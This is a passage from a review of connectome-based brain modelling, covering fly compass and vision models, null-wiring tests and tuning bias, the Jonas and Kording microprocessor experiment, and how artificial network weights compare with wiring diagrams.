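The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the number of neurons. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe what all the neurons are doing. In the six-neuron compass from the previous section, activity depends only on the direction the compass holds. If the neuron at 60° has an activity of 1.5, the direction must be either 16° or 104°. The neuron at 0° has an activity of 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so recording both neurons determines the activity of all six. Two well-placed recordings would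 also reveal much about the activity of a ring of 600 neurons. A network that can produce many unrelated patterns needs more recordings, even if it is small.

The theory also identifies the neurons whose recordings would improve the predictions most, which is useful because experimenters can rarely record every neuron. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied it to networks built on the connectomes of two fly circuits, the one that moves a larva's muscles and the adult's compass.

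These results come from a favorable case, though, because the teacher is also a simulation. The student is given the teacher's exact connections, which no real connectome provides, and the teacher has no neuropeptides or gap junctions. The worm model by Creamer's group could predict the activity of hidden neurons, which is some evidence that the approach also works in animals.

Better measurements of synaptic strength could also reduce the need for recordings. Lappalainen and colleagues built networks that recognize handwritten digits, copied only which neurons were connected, and trained the copies on the same task. The typical correlation between neural activity in the copies and the originals was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did, because denser wiring allows more ways to solve the task. When the copies also had rough estimates of the connection strengths,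 the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

### Which predictions needed more than wiring

Lappalainen and colleagues also trained versions of their visual model with some of the information withheld, which shows what each kind of prediction requires:

| Prediction | Full wiring and signs, but no training | Training, but no synapse counts | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a cell prefers light or dark | Good | Good | Good |
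| Whether T4 and T5 are selective for direction | Poor | Good | Good |
| Which direction they prefer | Poor | Poor | Better, but varies between models |

The "no training" models had random values for the 734 unknown numbers, yet they still predicted which cells prefer light and which prefer dark. This makes sense because the preference depends mainly on whether each connection excites or inhibits, and much less on its exact strength. One inhibitory step makes a cell respond in the opposite way to its source, and a second reverses the response again. Detecting the direction of motion also requires the right delays, which a connectome does not contain.

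Most of the successful feeding predictions were the simpler ones, about which neurons a strong stimulus reaches, whether it excites or inhibits them, and which neurons the signal has to pass through. The worm simulation by Randi's group used a similar method but did very poorly. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short pathways from sensory neurons to motor neurons, while Randi's group tried to predict the size of the response between any two neurons in the head.

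The fly's wiring also seems to keep many signals fairly local. Even the strongest sugar stimulus activated only 455 of the 127,400 simulated neurons (0.4%), though this number is probably low because the model has no background activity. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* treats the wiring as a set of linear equations and finds that small, nearly independent groups of neurons describe the activity best. Stimulating one group has little effect on the rest, even though short paths connect almost any two neurons. This is also a prediction from anatomy, and confirming it would require stimulating neurons in living flies.

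Some researchers predict the function of cells directly from the map. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) proposes that six little-studied cell types in the visual system help the fly see shapes. Seung, who had argued for large connectomes in the 2012 debate, worked out from the cells' inputs which part of the scene each should respond to, and concluded that they detect the orientation of edges. Recordings from these cells would be a particularly clean test of what a person can learn by reading the wiring.

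Circuits that sustain their own activity have been much harder to predict. The feeding model still worked well after its synapses were weakened by 30%, but a 1% change was enough to disrupt Yad and Nabila's compass networks. A taste signal only has to reach the motor neurons, which many different synaptic strengths allow. Very few strengths work for a compass network, so modellers have had to find them by training or constrain them with recordings.

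## Testing whether the wiring or the tuning produces the result

The fly models in the previous section combined the fly's wiring with parameters that modellers assumed, adjusted or trained. If such a model behaves like a fly, either the wiring or the tuning may be responsible, because a model with enough trained parameters can behave realistically even with very unsuitable wiring. Researchers try to separate the two by testing the model with a null wiring, a scrambled version of the connectome that keeps some of its statistics. If the scrambled model works as well as the original, the exact pattern of connections was not needed. If it works less well, the result depends on something that the scrambling destroyed.

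The most common method is to swap the targets of connections. Suppose neuron A contacts B, and C contacts D. After a swap, A contacts D and C contacts B, and every neuron still has as many inputs and outputs as before. After millions of swaps, hardly any of the original connections remain. This controls for the number of partners each neuron has, known as its degree, but not for the length of the connections, how often pairs of neurons connect in both directions, or the number of steps between the senses and the muscles.

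### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd model to show how much a trained component can do by itself. They simulated the worm's 302 neurons, with connection strengths based on synapse counts and signs based on neurotransmitters, and attached them to a simulated fly body. The body's 148 sensors measured the angles and movements of its legs and trunk, and the worm's 82 sensory neurons received an untrained random mixture of the sensors' signals. An artificial network called the decoder turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the 42 motors of the fly's legs.

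Brunton and colleagues trained only the decoder. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out variations and keeps those that raise a score. The score measured how closely the legs followed recordings of real walking flies.

The resulting animal walked very realistically. But worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about either animal from the model, and that realistic behavior does not require realistic biology. They add that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, because all the learning took place in the decoder.

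The journal eLife published *The digital sphinx* with its reviews in August 2026 and rated the evidence for the main claim as solid. But one reviewer notes that Brunton's group never tried a random network or a shuffled connectome, so their remark about random networks is still a guess. Another suggests that the model may not be meaningless, because worms crawl rhythmically and the decoder might have converted a real rhythm from the worm's circuits into steps. Brunton's group instead attribute the rhythm to the cycling legs, which drove the simulated neurons. Testing a shuffled worm connectome would help to settle this, but the main conclusion does not depend on the result, since one case of realistic walking with the wrong nervous system is enough to support it.

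The hardest question in the reviews is how anyone would have recognized the problem if the model had contained a fly's brain and sensible sensors. Serious models do contain these, and their builders can't tell from the walking alone whether they have the same problem.

### Virtual flies that play games

According to one of the reviewers, *The digital sphinx* was mainly a response to Eon Systems, a private company that described its simulated fly as "brain uploading" without publishing a paper or code. In September 2026, after the release of the male fly's connectome, people posted videos of other simulated flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

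Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator trained it heavily on one track, and it fails on others and makes little use of what it sees. Other projects train a flexible network on top of the connectome, or train the strengths of the connectome's own connections, which in Mineault's view makes the connectome "beside the point". He writes that "we have not uploaded flies". The game-playing flies are not emulations by the definition in the first section.

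Much can happen outside the connectome even without training, as a more careful project shows. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a homemade machine that runs the whole male map with the settings of Shiu's feeding model. Its software calculates motion from a webcam image and passes the result to the motion-detecting neurons T4 and T5. The simulated leg neurons then set the speed of the left and right motors on a small walking machine. Unlike the Doom fly, the machine also has motion sensors that send feedback to the simulated neurons for balance and leg position. The connectome links vision to steering, but ordinary software detects the motion and mechanical linkages produce the steps.

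Researchers at Janelia, the institute that produced the male map, presented a better grounded model at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026. According to 许 (2026), *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a news report in Chinese, they connected each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the matching sensory neurons. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons descending from the brain showed activity like that seen in living flies making similar movements. Activating these neurons while the digital fly walked forwards made it turn.

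This is much stronger evidence than a game provides, because the connections to the body follow anatomy and recordings from living flies could have contradicted the result. But the model still relies on machine learning. Testing a version with the same muscles and sensors but a scrambled nerve cord would show whether the wiring was necessary.

### When the scrambling changes too much

A comparison between real and null wiring can mislead if the two differ in a way nobody intended to test. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) simulated flies that searched for food by smell. Their brains were either a compressed version of the FlyWire map or a scrambled copy of it. After 600 generations of evolution, the scrambled brains were ahead by 0.20 or 0.22 units of fitness, depending on the scrambling method.

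In the real map, only 0.012% of the output from smell sensors goes straight to the neurons that carry commands to the body. Scrambling raised this to more than 10%, because it connects neurons without regard to their jobs. These direct connections act as shortcuts that allow quick reactions to a smell, which help in a simple simulated world. Park then scrambled only the interior of the brain, leaving every connection from a sensory group or to a motor group in place. The real wiring's fitness was now 0.002 higher than that of one scrambled version and 0.074 lower than that of the other. Adding shortcuts to the real wiring raised its fitness by 0.44, with gains in all ten runs. The first comparison had therefore measured the value of a shortcut. Even that advantage appeared only late in evolution, and Park found no difference in average fitness over the whole run, the main measure chosen in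 advance.

The length of connections can have a similar effect. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, trained the fly's wiring and four kinds of null to tell circles from stars and to judge which of two colors had more dots:

| Null wiring | What it keeps | Accuracy compared with the real wiring |
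|---|---|---|
| Targets chosen at random | Each neuron's number of outgoing connections | Higher |
| Random targets, then some connections removed | Total length of wiring | Higher |
| Synapses shuffled between pairs of neurons a similar distance apart | Total length, and the mix of short and long connections | Lower |
| Synapse counts shuffled among each neuron's existing targets at similar distances | Which neurons are connected, and the lengths | Lower |

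On the shapes, where guessing would score 50%, the real wiring scored 64% and wiring with random targets scored 70%. Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring performs best for the amount of wiring it uses. This holds only when the comparison networks have the same mix of short and long connections, since the networks in the second row use no more wiring in total and still do better. The model also allowed signals only three steps to get from the eye to the neurons that give the answer, which favors long connections.

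Comparisons with rewired networks also need to control for connection strengths, because a modeller who rewires a network has to decide which connections are strong. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, using maps of the connections between regions of the human brain. The placement of strengths accounted for 40 to 79% of the apparent advantage of adult brains over scrambled ones, depending on the null model.

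### Three ways to tune a comparison

Even a well-chosen null can perform worse than the real wiring simply because modellers tuned the model's unmeasured properties for the real wiring. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, by Yeyuan Liu, compares three procedures. In shared tuning, which Liu calls current practice, modellers adjust these properties until the real wiring works, then reuse the settings for the null. In separate tuning, they find the best settings for each wiring. In restricted tuning, they do the same but allow only settings that agree with independent measurements of the animal.

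Shared tuning favors the real wiring even when the wiring makes no difference. Suppose two wirings each score 0.9 at half of the possible settings and 0.5 at the rest, and that the good settings for one are unrelated to the good settings for the other. If a modeller keeps only the settings at which the real wiring scores 0.9, the null will average 0.7 at those settings and appear to lose by 0.2. With separate tuning, both reach 0.9 and the difference disappears. For scores that follow a bell curve, the size of this false advantage is

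bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ

where σ is the spread of the scores across settings, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ increases as fewer settings pass. It is 0.88 if 45% of settings pass and 1.75 if 10% do.

Liu measured the bias by comparing scrambled wirings with each other and labelling one of them "real". The false advantage was about 0.016 in a model of the fly's learning center, where nearly half of the settings passed, and 0.09 to 0.18 in a model of the compass, where 10 to 14% passed.

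Lappalainen's motion-vision model allows a test with a known answer. If its wiring is rotated by 180°, it should detect motion about as well as before, provided the directions it outputs are rotated too. Liu rotated the wiring but kept the settings and decoder trained on the real wiring, and the typical error rose from 5.25 to 7.01. Always predicting no motion gives an error of 5.77, and a wiring damaged by scrambling the spatial pattern of its synapses gave 5.74. With shared tuning, the nearly equivalent wiring therefore had a larger error than the damaged one in all 50 published models. After 20,000 more training steps, the rotated wiring (5.60) was still worse than the damaged one (5.47), although Liu calculated that the rotated wiring could reach 5.36.

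Brief retraining is thus not a fair test if it starts from values trained on the real wiring. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found a related problem in the same visual model. The network with the real wiring seemed to learn faster at first than a random network. The advantage vanished when both networks started from the same random values and the random one kept each neuron's number of partners, though Dhiman followed only the first few steps of training.

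### How an advantage became a deficit

The mushroom body, the fly's learning center, shows why separate tuning can also mislead. Its 5,177 Kenyon cells respond to odors and contact 96 output neurons, which influence whether the fly approaches or avoids a smell. Reward or punishment releases dopamine, which weakens the synapses of the Kenyon cells that are active at the time. Liu built a model of this circuit from the FlyWire synapse counts and trained it on 60 odors, one after another, each paired at random with reward or punishment. The score was the share of odors the model still classified correctly at the end. In the null model, the Kenyon cells exchanged their output connections at random.

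Liu tried 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured properties. The real wiring did better by 0.09 under both shared and separate tuning, but did worse by 0.09 under restricted tuning.

The share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype explains the reversal. α′β′ cells make up 917 of the 5,177 Kenyon cells, or 17.7%. In the model, their outputs help less than average with the task, so the real wiring does worse as their share of the active cells rises. The null is almost unaffected, because shuffling spreads the outputs of every subtype over all the cells. The real wiring does better than the null when the share is below about 15% and worse when it is above about 22%.

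Physiologists have found that α′β′ cells are the most easily excited subtype, so their share of the activity should be above 17.7%. Liu used this figure as the lower limit for the restricted tuning, but the real-wiring model learned well at only 26 of the 105 settings above it. Tuning the model until it works therefore mostly selects settings that a fly probably does not use.

Calcium imaging gives a more exact figure for the share:

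| Subtype | Cells | Active for an average odor | Active cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ | 1,771 | 10% | 177 |
| α′β′ | 917 | 30% | 275 |
| γ | 2,489 | 7% | 174 |

The share is 275 out of 626, or 44%. When Liu ran the model with shares between 34% and 50%, the real wiring learned well at only one of 120 settings, and its final score was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The shuffled wiring learned well at about a third of the settings. Flies can learn odors, so Liu concludes that the model is missing something and that the comparison does not show a fault in the fly's wiring. The same caution applies to the deficit of 0.09, which comes from settings where the model was already performing poorly.

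### Claims that survive

Two claims kept their sign under every procedure that Liu could apply:

| Advantage of the real wiring | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Restricted tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyon-cell outputs, compared with shuffled ones | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment, compared with mixed ones | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Compass wiring, compared with rewired versions, at remembering a direction | +0.72 | About +0.6 | No suitable measurements |

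The compass's real wiring held a bump of activity at 42% of the 400 settings tested, while rewired versions that kept each neuron's number of partners never did.

Yad and Nabila describe an earlier experiment whose results seem to conflict with Liu's. It compared the male fly's compass wiring with 30 rewired versions, again with the same numbers of partners. After training, the real wiring held a direction better than 24 of them, which could easily be chance, but all 30 kept track of turns better than the real wiring did. Liu varied only six properties shared across the circuit, whereas this experiment trained values for individual neurons. With that much freedom, a scrambled network can hold a heading without a ring. The evidence supports the claim that the fly's wiring is needed for a ring attractor, but not that it is needed for remembering a direction.

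Exact wiring also mattered in a study with almost no tuning. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, simulated the core of the larval fly's brain without fitting any properties of individual neurons. Therianos compared the real wiring with 1,000 null wirings that kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs and the total strength of its outputs. The nulls responded about as strongly as the real wiring and in nearly as many independent patterns. The main difference was that, when only a few inputs were active, the real wiring confined activity to a fifth of the network, while the nulls spread it over two thirds. Activity was still more confined in the real wiring than in nulls that also kept the number of connections between each pair of cell classes. This is good evidence that exact wiring controls where signals go in the simulation, although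 Therianos makes no claim about activity in a living larva.

The real wiring can outperform nulls on a task without explaining anything a fly does. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) trained a network with the male fly's wiring to add numbers with totals up to 100. It solved 92.8% of new sums, compared with 67.9% for nulls that kept each neuron's number of partners and were trained the same way. It also did better at matching sentences to a sequence of touches on the legs, scoring 61.6% compared with 44.2%. Flies do neither task, so the wiring must have some general property that makes a network easier to train. One candidate is two-way contact, since about 30% of the connections in the real map have a matching connection in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% in the nulls. Cho and colleagues suggest testing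 nulls that keep this property.

Comparisons with networks that have no fly wiring can also show when a result has been wrongly attributed to the wiring. Dhawan measured how much an image must change to reverse the direction of motion that Lappalainen's models detect. The fly models tolerated changes of 21 to 27% of the image's contrast. In most of the tests, this was about twice as much as a standard image-recognition network with the same number of trained values tolerated. But larger standard networks tolerated 15 to 25%, so the apparent benefit of fly wiring largely disappeared. Both kinds of network also responded to some versions of an illusion in which motion seems to reverse when light and dark swap at each step, so fly wiring is not needed to produce that response.

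### What a claim about wiring has to show

Anyone who claims that wiring explains a behavior should specify which feature of the wiring is responsible. They should then compare the connectome with a null model that changes that feature and as little else as possible. Each wiring should be tuned separately and equally thoroughly. The settings should agree with physiological measurements, and the model with the real wiring must still work at those settings. Liu also recommends comparing null models with each other to measure how large an advantage the procedure creates by itself.

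Even Liu's two surviving claims do not fully meet this demanding standard. The dopamine result comes from the same mushroom-body model that fails when its α′β′ cells are as active as in real flies. No independent measurements were available to restrict the settings for the compass.

Comparing a model with a null wiring can show only that a feature matters in the model. To find out whether it matters in the animal, researchers have to intervene there. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes how a team led by Gizem Özdil used a connectome model to identify ten types of neuron that probably coordinate grooming. The model predicted that activating one inhibitory type would stop grooming, and when the researchers activated it in living flies, the flies stopped almost immediately.

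But a model with scrambled wiring might have made the same prediction. The most convincing evidence would be an experimentally confirmed prediction that a model with the real wiring makes and equally well-tuned null models do not. Creamer's worm model comes close, because it predicted new responses better than its scrambled versions did.

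## The microprocessor experiment of 2017, a test with every part known

Every brain model in the preceding sections left out something that the living animal has, so missing information could always explain a failure. To find out whether complete information would be enough, researchers need a system with nothing missing, and they need to know beforehand how it works so that they can check the answer.

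Scientists had imagined such tests before. In 2002 Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, and suggested that biologists would shoot at many identical radios and record which damage caused which fault. In the story *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She correctly concludes that the screen needs the video card, but still doesn't know how a computer works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording ran a test of this kind on a real chip.

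### The chip and its three behaviors

The experiment used the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Atari's game console used a nearly identical version. The chip is built from transistors, switches in which the voltage at one terminal controls the current between two others. A group called Visual6502 had already mapped its wiring, much as biologists map a brain. They dissolved the casing in hot sulfuric acid, took 72 microscope images of the silicon and traced the connections with software and by hand. They found 3,510 transistors this way. Another 1,018, which hold wires at a default voltage, did not show up in the images, so the group inferred them from the rest of the circuit. The map was accurate enough for a simulated chip to run commercial games.

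The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the three games as three behaviors. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for the controls, so each "behavior" was a game starting up and drawing its pictures.

Engineers can explain this chip very well. It reads an instruction from memory, for example to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold eight binary digits each. A decoder then switches on the circuits that carry out the instruction, and the chip moves on to the next one. It adds in columns, as people do on paper, using two rules for each column:

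sum digit = 1 if an odd number of the three inputs (two digits and the incoming carry) are 1

outgoing carry = 1 if at least two of the three inputs are 1

Eight columns can add any of 65,536 pairs of numbers, but a person only has to learn the eight possible cases for one column. Each column consists of logic gates, small groups of transistors that compute simple functions such as "not both". This explanation easily passes the test from the first section, since it is short, identifies the parts that matter and predicts what a broken column will do. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether someone using the usual methods of neuroscience would find it.

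### Breaking one transistor at a time

They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame:

| Result | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game fails | 186 | 5% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

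Disabling any one of 186 transistors stops only one of the games. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game. A neuroscientist who found neurons like these might mistakenly say that some of them were for *Donkey Kong*.

A hypothetical fault shows how this can happen. Suppose the lowest column of the adder can no longer pass on a carry. In binary, 3 + 4 is 011 + 100, which needs no carry, so the answer is still 7. But 3 + 5 is 011 + 101, which does need one, so the broken adder gives 6. If *Pitfall* needs only sums like 3 + 4 while it starts up, and *Donkey Kong* needs 3 + 5, the fault will stop only *Donkey Kong*. *Donkey Kong* cannot start without the broken part, but the part's job is to carry digits, which a fourth game or a later level of *Pitfall* might also need.

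The method also differed from the laser experiments on worms. Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing it to stay on, which is more like making a neuron fire constantly than killing it. Forcing transistors off might have given different counts, but interpreting them would have posed the same problem.

### Watching the chip run

The other analyses looked for patterns in the wiring or in the chip's activity. An algorithm for finding cell types in connectomes sorted the transistors around three registers into groups, including some that store information and some that invert signals. Jonas and Kording call this result "superficially impressive" but point out that the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Their criticism seems a little harsh, since the groups reflected real differences in what the transistors do. But the algorithm did not show how the transistors work together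 to execute an instruction.

They counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike. They then plotted tuning curves, which show how a cell's firing rate changes with some feature of the world, in this case the brightness of the last pixel drawn in *Space Invaders*. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording showed have no direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because stages of the game differ in both brightness and computation.

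Correlations between transistors also looked like those in brains. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent badly mispredicted how often many of them would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in groups of neurons and often hope to learn from it how the neurons interact. In the chip, it came from very simple interactions and did not help identify them. Average activity in different areas of the chip also showed rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of its computation.

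Another method, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one region improves predictions of another's activity. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

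Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimension reduction, which tries to describe the activity of many units with a few underlying signals. Their version approximates the table of activity, X, as

X ≈ WH

where H lists a small number of signals over time and W gives the amount of each signal in each transistor. No entry in W or H can be negative. They reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals and compared these with 25 known signals inside the chip. Two followed the clock that times the chip's operations, and another followed the switch between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they do not explain how it processes an instruction. Jonas and Kording could also name them only because they already had the list of 25.

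### Is a chip too different from a brain?

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some listeners said they had once had the same idea, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told the magazine that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses, have backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn. In a brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a chip can run any number of programs.

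SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), a blog post, develops the point about software. The three games run on identical hardware and differ only in their instructions, so breaking the hardware to explain one game confuses hardware with software. A fairer experiment would test which transistors the chip needs to add, compare or store numbers. Damage to a specific part of the brain often removes a specific ability, which suggests that brains are not general-purpose machines of this kind.

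Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about generalizing from chips to brains. But they argue that many differences between the two make the chip easier to study, since it has one type of component, behaves identically every time and allows any experiment. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), a public question session, Jonas added that brains recover from damage in ways that make experiments like theirs even harder to interpret. However, Haspel and colleagues, including Kording, list the 6502 among older processors with features intended to prevent reverse engineering, which would make the chip harder to study.

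The objection about software is a good reason not to dismiss all experiments that remove parts. Killing neurons worked well for the worm's touch circuit, where the cells have fairly specific functions and the map had already narrowed the search. But the objection is a much weaker defense of the tuning curves and rhythms, which were misleading because activity can accompany a computation without contributing to it. This is just as possible in a brain.

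### Simple games and simple methods

The games were also poor stand-ins for behavior. Starting up a game involves many kinds of computation at once, and the only measure of damage was whether a picture appeared. Jonas and Kording accept this, and say that breaking transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. They avoided writing special programs because neuroscientists cannot make a brain perform just one computation. This restriction is fair in a test of neuroscience, but it means that their result does not show how much researchers could learn from complete data if they also chose every input to suit the question.

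Other critics blamed the methods or the people using them. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure does not mean that a field working for decades with specialized tools would fail too. Jonas said that many neuroscientists accepted the criticism of every method except the one they used.

Better methods do help. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a network of 19 artificial neurons that had evolved in simulation to play *Space Invaders*. It averaged 337 points, better than random moves (148) but far worse than a person (1,652). Removing an output neuron labelled 0 had little effect. Removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection, even though removing the whole neuron also removes this connection.

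The reason is that neuron 0 stands for "no action". One input excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it:

| Exciting input | Self-inhibition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Plays normally |
| Present | Removed | Freezes |
| Removed | Present | Plays normally |
| Removed | Removed | Plays normally |

Removing one connection at a time makes the exciting input look irrelevant. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead used the Shapley value, which is a part's average effect on the score when parts are added in every possible order. If normal play scores 1 and freezing scores 0, the circuit scores 1 with both connections missing. Adding the input first lowers the score to 0, and adding the self-inhibition then restores it to 1. If the self-inhibition is added first, neither addition changes the score. The input's average effect is therefore −1/2 and the self-inhibition's is +1/2,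 which correctly shows that they work against each other.

Even with only 19 neurons, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to estimate the Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the neurons. The 6502 has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors, and many more combinations of three or more. Fakhar and Hilgetag also stress that the Shapley value does not show what a part computes. They used it to decide where to look, but they found the explanation by examining the neurons' activity, and they already knew that neuron 0 meant "no action".

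### Complete data and suitable concepts

Engineers have no more data about the 6502 than Jonas and Kording had. They understand it because they think in terms of registers, adders and logic gates, and know how to divide the chip into them. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained some. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows what the corresponding modules of a brain are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy. Lewicki compares neuroscience to astronomy when astronomers had records of how the planets moved but no concept of gravity.

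The theory of ring attractors, the right concept for the fly's compass, was more than two decades older than the map. Biologists had no comparable theory for the worm's nerve ring.

The chip experiment supports the limited conclusion that standard analyses of complete data can fail to explain a system even when a good explanation exists. It can't show that complex systems are impossible to understand, because students routinely learn how processors work. Jonas and Kording blame the approaches that neuroscientists were taking. They already had a perfect simulation of their chip, so the experiment also suggests that the perfect simulation of the worm that Haspel's group want to build would leave much still to explain.

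*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the argument to artificial intelligence, claiming that current methods for interpreting trained networks repeat the same mistake on systems many millions of times larger. This goes beyond the evidence, because Jonas and Kording did not test those methods. Some of the methods are also experiments, not just searches for correlations. For example, researchers replace a network's internal activity and observe how its output changes.

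### Whether a trained network has a short description

People designed the 6502 using the same concepts that explain it. But nobody designs the weights of a trained network, so there may be no equivalent concepts to find. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which people understand, can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Training then produces millions of weights, which describe the network completely but which nobody has managed to condense.

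They suspect that systems with broad abilities have no short explanation. By 2019, engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the smaller versions were unreadable. People recognize roughly 30,000 categories of object and seem to store more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

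Lillicrap and Kording also argue from the size of the game Go. If a game lasts 800 moves with 100 options each, there are 100^800, or 10^1600, possible games. Singling out one game would take about 5,300 facts, each ruling out half of the games that remain. But the number of possible games is a poor guide to how long a description of the best strategy must be. In Nim, where players take counters from heaps, the number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get larger, yet one short rule wins from every position that can be won. People have long tried to reduce expert play at Go to a few rules and have largely failed, which is better evidence that its best strategy has no short description.

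If a network's abilities cannot be compressed, no new concept will produce a short account of everything it does, and people may have to settle for understanding how it learned. If they can be compressed, researchers who have all the weights may just lack the right concepts, like someone trying to understand the 6502 without ever having heard of an adder.

Some parts of a network could have a short explanation even if others don't. We can explain how the 6502 adds without shortening the code of *Donkey Kong*. Similarly, a network might store a long list of facts about balloons but use a simple procedure to look one up. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is therefore much stronger against a compact account of a whole network than against an account of one behavior. How neatly trained networks separate procedures from facts is an open question.

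An explanation can also be useful without being perfect. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) treats understanding as a matter of degree. It defines the goal of reverse engineering as a faithful and economical summary, so storing a simulation of the whole system does not count. Lillicrap and Kording accept that rough summaries can help, for example in predicting eye movements, but doubt that one could perform a task as complicated as recognizing objects.

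They allow that brains might be easier to understand than artificial networks, if brains are more modular, and that future AI systems might understand networks that people cannot. They also set a demanding standard for any intermediate language that someone might yet find. It should let a programmer write a powerful image-recognition network directly, without training it. Engineers met that standard for the 6502 when they designed it, but in 2019 nobody could meet it for image recognition, even with access to every weight of a working network.

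## What artificial network weights specify that a wiring diagram omits

A connectome shows only which connections are not zero, as Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) write in *Visualizing Weights*. They imagine that neuroscientists would give a great deal for the weights that people who study artificial networks get for free. A trained network comes as a file of weights and a fairly short program that defines how to use them. Together, these supply most of what a connectome leaves out:

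| | Connectome | Artificial network's files |
|---|---|---|
| Which units connect | Mostly, but with missing contacts and often no gap junctions | Exact |
| Sign | Absent from the images, so researchers predict it from transmitters or genes | Exact |
| Strength | Synapse counts or sizes, as a rough guide | Exact |
| How each unit responds to its input | Absent | Exact |
| Timing | Absent | The program fixes the order of the steps |
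| Signals outside the wires | Absent | The network has none |
| Change through learning | One moment in an animal's life | Final weights, which normally stay fixed, and earlier versions if the developer kept them |
| Current state | Absent | Not in the files, but anyone with the input can compute it |
| Copying, resetting and intervening | Impossible, because the mapped animal is dead | Easy |

The rule for how an artificial unit responds to its input usually fits on one line. Mineault writes that a mechanical simulation of a real neuron would need the full shape of its branches and the concentrations of dozens of ion channels. The group that modelled the fly's motion vision had to find 734 unknown parameters by training, while an artificial network's files already contain all of its parameters.

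Artificial networks also seem to depend more on the strengths and signs of their connections than a fly's brain does. In many layers of a language model, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so a wiring diagram would rule out almost nothing about what the network computes. The fly's wiring is so sparse that the pattern of connections alone was enough to reveal the ring in the compass circuit.

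The table's entry on signals outside the wires needs a qualification. Most of today's language models are transformers, which use a step called attention to calculate how strongly each word should draw on each earlier word. The network repeats this calculation for every text, so its effective connections change with the context, somewhat as they do when a neuromodulator reaches a crab's stomach circuit. Unlike a wiring diagram of that circuit, the network's files contain the complete rule for calculating the change.

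### One diagram with three outcomes

A network of three units is enough to show what the extra information settles. Unit A excites units B and C, and C also connects to B. Each unit adds up its inputs and sets a negative total to zero. A has an activity of 1, and every strength is 1 unless the table gives another value:

| C's effect on B | Strength from A to B | Activity of B |
|---|---|---|
| Excites | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
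| Inhibits | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Inhibits | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The wiring diagram is the same three arrows in every row, so it allows all three outcomes. Stated weights allow only one.

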